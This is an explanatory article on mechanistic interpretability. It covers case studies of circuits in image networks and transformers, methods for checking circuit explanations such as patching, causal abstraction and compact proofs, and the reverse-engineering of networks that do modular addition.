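# The role of detailed, verified case studies in mechanistic interpretability

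## What is a case study in mechanistic interpretability, and what is it for?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A case study in this field is a close investigation of what one feature, component, circuit or small network computes and how. An explanation is better verified when it has passed more tests that could have shown it was wrong. These tests can be interventions on the network, predictions about its behaviour or mathematical proofs.

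A neural network is a large calculation made of simple steps. Its input, such as a picture or a passage of text, is represented as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function, which in many networks turns negative results into zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, until the last layer produces the output. A neuron is one unit in a layer between the input and the output, and its activation is its value on a given input. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them over many examples towards values that give good outputs.

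Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only a network's training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Testing a network from the outside reveals only a limited amount about these mechanisms, because a test covers a finite set of inputs and two networks can agree on all of them while computing the answers differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), accordingly defines mechanistic work as the study of activations and weights in relation to behaviour.

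### The parts of a transformer

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each token position then has its own vector that the layers update, called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the stream as a communication channel, because the layers pass information to one another through it and it does no processing itself.

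Each layer adds its output to the stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside a normalisation step,

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron") is the output of its block of neurons. After the last layer, the stream equals the original token vectors plus everything the components have added, so a researcher can ask what one head contributed to an answer.

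An attention head moves information from some positions in the text to others. Separate weights determine which positions it draws on and what it copies from them, so researchers can study the two separately. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". An attention head can match the second "Aunt" with the first, draw on the token after the first, and copy "Sally" to the current position.

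An MLP layer works on each position separately. It maps the position's vector to a wider set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

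Some predictions need only the direct path, in which a token's vector passes straight down the stream to the logits. This path is enough to capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Predicting "Sally" after the second "Aunt" depends on earlier text and so needs attention. Elhage and colleagues worked almost entirely on attention, using models with at most two layers and no MLP neurons. They had had much less success with MLP layers and called the omission a major weakness.

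### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. A well-known early example comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to curves at a different angle. Each of these neurons corresponds to one feature. When a feature has no single corresponding neuron, as is often the case, researchers look for it as a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of many neurons.

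The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as units that cannot be split into simpler independent factors, whether or not people have a name for them. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature in relation to a concept. The feature's activation must predict the presence of the concept, and changing the activation must change the associated behaviour. Under this definition, a correlation alone is not enough to identify a feature.

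A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its incoming weights show that window detectors excite it when they fire in the upper part of its field of view, and wheel detectors excite it when they fire in the lower part.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what changes. If the account of the car neuron is right, ablating the wheel detectors should weaken its response to photographs of cars. (Activation patching, a close relative, copies in a value from another run of the model.)

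Many neurons are harder to interpret than the car detector. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite this neuron as much as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle visual property they all share. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. They also make connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 relations that nobody can consider individually.

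The sparse autoencoder is a popular attempt to get round this. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. An encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, a decoder $D$ tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$, and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other penalises activity in $z$ to keep most of its entries at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Sharkey and colleagues cite a single feature from such an autoencoder that was more accurate than a dataset's official labels for whether sentences were grammatical. Usually, though, no feature or small set of features matches the concept a researcher wants. The reconstruction also loses information. When researchers ran GPT-4 on the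 output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted about as poorly as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### What sets a case study apart

A case study makes a claim about one particular object, and that claim can be false. A method, such as a sparse autoencoder, is a procedure that researchers can run on any network. A benchmark compares methods on fixed tasks, and may show that one performs better than another without explaining how any network works. A theory makes a claim about networks in general, for example that they represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues describe four such hypotheses behind current research and note that nobody has rigorously proven them.

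In practice, the boundary between method and case study is less clear. In circuit discovery, for example, researchers choose a task, treat the network as a graph of components, and intervene on the components to find those that matter for the task. Much of this has become routine, and a program called ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) automates part of it. ACDC returns a list of relevant components and connections, which becomes a case study only once someone starts working out what each component does. That means guessing its function, designing an experiment that could prove the guess wrong, and starting again when it does. Sharkey and colleagues describe this stage as resting largely on intuition.

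### Four uses

The simplest use of a case study is to show that something inside a network can be understood at all. In 2020 this was in doubt. Some researchers held that image networks relied on little more than texture, and that other researchers had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. Olah and colleagues expected a mess when they began tracing connections, but they found they could read the procedure for detecting curves from the weights. Each curve detector takes its input mainly from simpler detectors in the previous layer. The weights are positive where a simpler detector's orientation matches the curve at that point, and negative where it opposes it.

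One success like this shows that understanding is possible, but is little evidence of how often it is achievable. Researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability". Attempts to understand arbitrary circuits have been less successful.

Case studies also suggest general hypotheses. In the layer after the car neuron, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than forming another clean car detector. To explain this, Olah and colleagues proposed superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Induction heads, the attention heads that complete patterns such as "Aunt Sally", led to a bolder hypothesis. They can leave a visible bump in the curve that tracks a model's error during training.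 In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) speculated that every valley in the landscape that training descends might reflect some circuit.

A single case can also refute a general claim, and a tiny artificial network works as well as a large one if the claim was meant to cover both. An early version of the hypothesis that concepts are directions held that every feature takes up just one dimension. Several later papers argued against this, and Sharkey and colleagues count it as refuted. Lecomte and others showed in 2024 that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give every feature its own. Barez and colleagues cite this result against the natural inference that polysemantic neurons are a sign of superposition.

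Finally, case studies provide circuits whose correct description is already known, which developers need to test tools for finding circuits. ACDC was tested this way, and *EXP-CAM* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers, credits it with rediscovering known transformer circuits.

Researchers can also create a known answer by compiling a simple program into a network's weights or by training a network to have a chosen property. The answer is then less open to dispute, but the network may be unlike those that ordinary training produces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of deliberately trained test models depends strongly on the training method. When people instead work out a circuit in a real network by hand, the answer is only as good as their study, and an error in it would count against a tool that got the circuit right.

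### Neural networks as objects of natural science

Much of this way of working goes back to *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues compared their position to that of biology in the early days of the microscope. The microscope had been neglected for some fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through it, including cells. His discovery changed biology even though it was qualitative.

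Olah and colleagues made three claims: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks (the universality hypothesis). They modeled the list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which survive while the third turned out to be badly wrong. They knew this when they chose the parallel, and thought a strong statement was worth making even if it might prove false.

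Their evidence was uneven. They had seven separate arguments for the curve detectors, ranging from the photographs that excite the neurons to a version of the circuit with weights set by hand. Their evidence for circuits was a few worked examples, all from InceptionV1. They offered only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality, chiefly that curve detectors and one other low-level feature appeared in four image networks. Six years later, Barez and colleagues find support for a weak form of universality, in which different networks arrive at similar algorithms. They find less support for the strong form, in which the internal representations themselves converge.

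The value of any one case study depends heavily on whether universality holds. If it does, work on one model carries over to the next, and researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

*Zoom In* also proposed a standard of evidence. The field was what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers did not agree on what to study, what methods to use, or how to judge the results. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues wanted empirical claims about particular networks that could be falsified, like claims about an organism. Small circuits suit that standard because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.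 The drawback is scope, since a claim about a dozen neurons is much narrower than a claim about what a model will do. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits.

Olah argues that starting from the behaviour of interest and searching downwards, though quicker, makes it too easy for researchers to find what they expect. For example, a simple classifier trained on one layer of an image network might detect dog heads from the activations even if that layer has no dog-head detector, only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes that the next layer will combine.

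Researchers have continued to call for scientific standards since the early work on image networks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three.

Other disciplines have debated case studies for much longer. In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, Flyvbjerg (2006) writes about social science and rejects the views that one cannot generalise from a single case and that cases are useful mainly for generating hypotheses. Drawing on Kuhn, Flyvbjerg concludes that a discipline without many thorough case studies is ineffective because it lacks a steady supply of exemplars.

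This may not carry over to neural networks. The mathematics of sparse autoencoders came from decades of work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing, not from a circuit in a trained model. But a main reason for applying them to language models was superposition, the idea that Olah and colleagues had drawn from studying a car detector. Does progress in mechanistic interpretability require detailed, verified case studies, and does their small number hold back the field's theory?

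## How can a claimed explanation of a circuit be checked?

A case study's strength depends on which wrong explanations its tests would have caught. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts a mechanistic explanation as valid only if it refers to real entities inside the model, follows a causal chain step by step, and makes predictions that could fail. Looking at which inputs activate a neuron takes little work but tests little of this. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but the work required grows quickly with the size of the network.

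### Ten neurons that detect curves

For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying ten curve-detecting neurons in a single layer of InceptionV1, though they had expected to need a week. They split the claim that these neurons detect curves into four parts. Curves themselves must cause the neurons to fire, rather than something that tends to accompany them. The neurons must also respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, have no unrelated second function, and together cover all orientations.

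The quickest test is feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. For the curve detectors, this always produced curves, even when the researchers also optimised for varied images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so the result is evidence that curves cause the neuron to activate. But the test shows only what activates the neuron most strongly, and the neuron could respond to something else at the moderate levels that photographs usually produce.

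Cammarata and colleagues therefore sorted real photographs by how strongly they excited one of the ten neurons. The top photographs contained clean curves in the expected orientation, and those that excited the neuron less contained curves that were too flat or tilted. Many of the top photographs also showed clocks, so the sorting could not settle whether the neuron detected curves or clocks. To find out, the researchers calculated the contribution of each neuron in the previous layer by multiplying its activation by its weight into the neuron they were studying. They then generated images to match the mixture of contributions, and these images showed the curves.

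Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the activations. Almost all strong activations came from crops with curves. But strong activations are rare. The neuron fires on only 11% of inputs, mostly weakly, and most of the crops labelled as curves activated it barely or not at all. When the researchers weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and the contribution images did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This explanation may well be right, but it uses one of the study's tools to explain away a mismatch found with another.

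The researchers also drew their own curves, because photographs aren't labelled with the orientation and radius of the curves in them. Some drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on real images. Changing the colour made little difference. Sharp corners were a harder test, because a neuron that responded to any shape with the right orientation would have responded to them too. The neurons responded more weakly to corners than to curves, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners off. The drawings also revealed a flaw, since barely visible changes in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

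To learn how the neurons work, researchers have to read the weights, which can also reveal a second cause of firing that no test image included. In the curve circuit, edge filters feed rough line detectors, these feed detectors for lines and small curves, and those feed the ten neurons. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, says in the Alignment Newsletter that the circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, which he says cuts the amount to explain roughly fiftyfold. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause in the weights, but they did not understand the role of many small weights.

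In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a curve detector from scratch. They set every weight by hand and, according to Shah, did so without looking at the original weights. On drawn curves, its neurons responded much like the originals in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations. If the explanation had missed a step, the copy would probably not have worked. Shah notes that the copy does not handle colours and textures as the original does, so the explanation accounts for how the neurons respond to a curve's geometry better than for how they tolerate varied surfaces. A working copy shows that an algorithm can detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm still comes from InceptionV1's own weights.

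The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda calls this work a gold standard in his list of papers, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List*. Nanda says the researchers substituted the hand-coded neurons into the circuit and compared performance. This is a harder test than testing with drawn curves, because the later layers must be able to use the copy's output.

### Ablation and activation patching

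Researchers can't draw a picture of what activates an attention head, so they study language models mostly through interventions. The simplest is ablation, which replaces the head's output, but the result depends on the replacement. Setting the output to zero can put later layers in a state that never arises in normal use, and any drop in performance may come from that rather than from lost information. Using an average value is usually less disruptive. Ablation can also miss an important head if another head supplies the same information.

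Activation patching uses a pair of inputs. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", which a model should continue with "Mary". If Mary gives the apple instead, the answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the first sentence (the clean run) and saves its activations. Then the researcher runs it on the second (the corrupted run), but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. The score $L$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the share of the behaviour that the patch recovers is

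$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The share is then $(2+1)/(3+1)$, or 75%.

That figure depends on the scale. If we consider only the two names, these logit differences give "Mary" a probability of 95% on the clean run, 27% on the corrupted run and 88% after patching, so the same patch recovers about 90% of the lost probability.

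The shares of different components also do not have to add up to 100%. If one head passes its result to another, patching either may recover the same 75%. The direction of patching matters too. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether a component can restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

A high share shows that the component carries information that distinguishes the two sentences, but not which information. Swapping Mary and John changes both which name occurs twice and where the repeated name first appeared, and a head might carry either fact. To find out which one it carries, the researcher needs more pairs of sentences that differ in only one of these respects.

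### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a whole circuit, researchers run it without the rest of the model. They cut every connection outside the circuit and replace the values those connections carried with substitutes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about a war that lasted from 1973 to "19", which the model should complete with a number above 73. The substitutes can come from a run on the same sentence with 1901 as the starting year, which removes the need for a number above 73 and changes little else.

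Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run in this way, reproduces the model's behaviour. If $s$ is a score such as the logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, one common measure is the average over the task's examples of

$$\lvert s(M(x),y) - s(C(x),y)\rvert^k, \qquad k = 1 \text{ or } 2,$$

where a lower value means a more faithful circuit. The measure compares the circuit with the model and not with the right answer, so a faithful circuit should also repeat the model's mistakes.

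Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve, since the entire model is perfectly faithful to itself. Wang and colleagues, who in 2023 published a circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, therefore added two criteria. The first is completeness, which means that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same set of components $K$ from the circuit and from the full model. Performance should drop equally in both, whichever components are in $K$. If it drops less in the full model, the model must have been using something that the circuit lacks.

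A circuit is minimal if it contains no superfluous components. Removing a component $v$ on its own may have little effect even if $v$ matters, because a backup may take over. Wang and colleagues therefore required only that for each $v$ there is some set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ makes a clear difference once $K$ is removed. Both criteria are hard to check in full. A circuit with 20 components has more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers test only some of them.

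Shi and colleagues replaced this search with three statistical tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random example. In the independence test, the scores of the model without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores. In the minimality test, researchers remove the circuit's connections one at a time and compare the damage with that from removing a randomly added connection.

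The tests covered six published circuits, two from transformers compiled from short programs and four found in trained models.

| Circuit's task | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compute the share of one token | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continue a repeated pattern (induction) | Small trained transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
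| Predict a variable name in Python documentation | Small trained transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name a later year (greater-than) | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Identify the indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two failures in GPT-2 small are less serious than they look. The equivalence test considers only whether the circuit or the full model scores higher, so a circuit that always scores slightly lower fails just as one that scores much lower does. Both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either less faithful.

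Passing results also call for some caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one. Oddly, for the two GPT-2 circuits, they found that removing the entire model did less harm than removing the circuit alone when they took substitute values from similar sentences. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

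### Testing the steps of an explanation

A circuit could meet all of these criteria even if the account of what its parts compute is wrong. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed from 2021, tests that account directly. Researchers write a simpler causal model of the computation and match each of its variables to a part of the network. Then they intervene on both and compare the outputs.

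For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and stores the result in a certain group of neurons. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, saves the activations of those neurons, and inserts them into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 12, which is the stored 9 plus the 3 from the second run. The share of such exchanges with the predicted outcome is called interchange intervention accuracy. An ordinary ablation would show that the neurons matter, but this test can fail if they hold something other than the sum, such as only the second number.

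Causal scrubbing, introduced by Chan and colleagues in 2022, replaces many activations at once. An explanation implies that certain inputs are interchangeable for a given component. If a head only copies the previous word, its activation on one text should work as well as its activation on any other text with the same previous word. Researchers make such replacements throughout the network, and fill the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs. If performance drops, the explanation has left out something that matters. The method is much less sensitive to needless detail than to omissions. At the extreme, an explanation that treats every part of the input as relevant to every component permits no replacements, so it passes perfectly.

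Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that both methods judge an explanation mainly by the network's output and tend not to check whether the intermediate values match. They treat the network as a sequence of steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the explanation as a sequence $h_1, \dots, h_n$. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after step $i$ into the terms of the explanation, and $\gamma_i$ translates back. For every step, the following must hold on all but a small share $\epsilon$ of inputs:

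$$\begin{aligned}
\text{prefix equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x)) \\
\text{component equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x))) \\
\text{prefix replaceability:}\quad & t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x)))) \\
\text{component replaceability:}\quad & t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))
\end{aligned}$$

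The equivalence axioms compare intermediate values. The replaceability axioms replace part of the network with the matching part of the explanation and compare the final answers. Each type has a component version, which tests one step on its own, and a prefix version, which tests all the steps up to a given point together because small errors can build up from one step to the next.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained to judge whether a logical formula can be made true. Each formula had ten clauses and five variables, so there were 32 ways to assign true or false to the variables. By their account, the first layer parses the formula into clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer respond to whether the formula holds under various assignments, and the output is positive if any of these neurons fires.

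The researchers tested two descriptions of what the neurons compute. In the simpler one, each neuron fires if the formula holds under any of a certain set of assignments. The other uses a decision tree for each neuron. The simpler description failed to predict which neurons were active on up to 31% of formulas, against 18% for the trees. But when the researchers put each description into the network, the simpler one changed the final answer on only 0.3% of formulas, against 1.3% for the trees. Testing only the output would therefore have favored the simpler description, even though it predicted the neurons' activity less accurately.

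The axioms leave researchers some freedom in choosing translations. To get these results, Palumbo and colleagues had to set active neurons to 2, well above the 0.5 at which they counted a neuron as active. Without the higher value, the tree version changed about a quarter of the answers. They also tested a published explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched the network on every test input when they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same downstream effects. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step of the explanation failed the equivalence axioms outright.

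### Proofs of performance

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a different standard, which is that a good explanation should make possible a short proof that a network is accurate. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Their explanation is that the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, and copies what it attends to.

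If a network has only about 17 million possible inputs, anyone can prove its accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes no understanding of the network and about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip most of the inputs, but it must then allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues describe this as a pessimal ablation, in which the proof assumes that the omitted parts take whatever values would hurt accuracy most, instead of the zero or average an ordinary ablation would insert.

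A proof that treated where the head attends separately from what it copies needed about $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that used more of the explanation took around $2^{21}$ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70%, and some variants guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues trace much of this drop to small irregularities in the weights. These do little harm in practice, but unless a proof establishes how they combine, its guarantee must allow for the worst combination.

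A weak guarantee is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is false, since these networks were almost perfect. Even a strong guarantee is little evidence of understanding unless the proof is also short. In surprise accounting, a related proposal, an explanation's length also counts against it. Larger models are difficult because every additional component adds its own irregularities.

Other researchers have tried to prove narrower claims about circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs and substitute values, whereas ordinary tests check only samples. The method relies on exact verification software, which restricts it to small models and simple image datasets, as Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Circuits*.

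### How a wrong explanation can pass

In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how examples can mislead. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in the language model BERT, and often found a clear pattern. When they repeated this with another dataset, the same neuron showed a different but equally clear pattern. Each dataset covered only a narrow range of English, which made the neuron seem to represent one simple concept. The drawn curves in the InceptionV1 study guard against this kind of error, but comparable test sentences are much harder to construct.

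Patching can also mislead, particularly when researchers patch only one direction within a component, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. For example, a component might have two values, $a$ and $b$. The value $a$ is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use $b$, but $b$ is normally always 0. If a researcher patches the diagonal direction, which mixes $a$ and $b$ equally, from a "Mary" run into a "John" run, the component goes from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The change in $b$ changes the output, so the researcher concludes that this direction carries the answer, even though neither value passes the answer on in normal operation. Patching the whole component would have given $(1, 0)$ and left the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in GPT-2 small, including on the indirect-object task.

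In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because reasonable explanations also meet it, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides accept that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about when such a change reveals a mechanism that the network normally uses. Patching the whole component is still an easy precaution, though the reply gives reason not to reject an explanation just because it fails that check.

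More than one explanation can also pass every test. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of A and B is true", keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also meet the standard of causal abstraction on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if the aim is to predict and control a network. If the aim is to find out which algorithm the network uses, the usual criteria are too weak. Tiny networks may exaggerate the problem because they have few inputs on which an explanation could fail. In larger networks, though, nobody can list all the competing explanations to check them.

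Then there is the choice of examples. Anani and colleagues cite work in which one popular discovery method returned markedly different circuits when researchers merely paraphrased the prompts. Their remedy is to run a discovery method 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the examples, and keep only the components that turn up consistently. If each run drops an example with probability $p$, and a component must appear with probability above $\tau$, then with 99.9% confidence it will stay in the circuit after any

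$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of examples. With their usual settings for image models, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this comes to a single change. The largest guarantee they report covers 59 changes, which by the same formula requires each run to drop about 99% of the examples.

On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than the ordinary method's circuits, with no loss of accuracy on similar prompts. In an image network, the components that dropped out of the circuit for digital watches responded mostly to hands and wrists, which suggests that the ordinary circuit had included components for the watch's surroundings as well as the watch.

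The accuracy figures for images are harder to interpret. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept itself. But they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, and a circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails is also unfaithful to the network, by the definition above. The guarantee covers only stability, so if a discovery method made the same mistake on every sample, the resulting circuit would still be certified.

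## What did the study of networks that do modular arithmetic and group multiplication show?

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have reverse-engineered small networks trained on modular addition or similar tasks, and most of these studies changed how people interpreted the earlier ones. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

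### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as tokens with no built-in order or size, and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers concluded that the network adds by rotating points around a circle.

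For a whole number $k$, which they call a frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding turns each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. Raising $a$ by 1 moves the point by the angle $w_k$, so adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. The network has only the coordinates, though, and its attention and MLP layers combine them according to two trigonometric identities. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two angles, these are

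$$\begin{aligned}
\cos(\alpha+\beta) &= \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta \\
\sin(\alpha+\beta) &= \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.
\end{aligned}$$

The last weights compare the result with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

This step is only a weighted sum, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers that the weights can store. The total reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

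Modulus 5 is small enough to work by hand. With $k=1$, each step round the circle is 72°, so 3 sits at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 sits at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum. That is the point at 144°, where 2 sits, and 3 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 5. The scores for each candidate are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
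|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Every frequency gives the right answer a score of 1, but a wrong answer's score varies from one frequency to another, so adding up the scores widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. This matters far more with modulus 113, where a single frequency would put the right answer only 0.0015 ahead of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

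The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues found them by rewriting the weights as mixtures of waves (a Fourier transform). A random table of 113 numbers would contain all 56 possible frequencies, but the embedding contained only six in more than negligible amounts, and later layers used five of those. Sines and cosines at these five frequencies also made up almost all of the map from neurons to logits. Along the ten directions this map uses, the activations closely matched the sines and cosines of $w_k(a+b)$, as the identities predict. These functions explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

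Ablations also supported the account. Their effect was measured by loss, the quantity that training minimises, which rises as a network gives less probability to the right answers. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else cut it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

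Nanda and colleagues showed that the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, but left unexplained how the neurons compute these products. The neurons apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and can't multiply two numbers directly. Much of the later disagreement was about how the neurons produce these outputs with ReLUs.

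### Grokking and progress measures

The researchers wanted to understand the network partly because of how it learns. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly and nearly all the others wrongly, which suggests that it had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and others named this delayed generalisation "grokking" in 2022.

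Nanda and colleagues turned two of their ablations into progress measures to find out whether the network learned the algorithm suddenly or gradually. They could compute these measures for saved copies of the network from any point in training. *Restricted loss* is the loss on all pairs when only the terms for the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive the removal, so excluded loss rises as the network stops relying on them.

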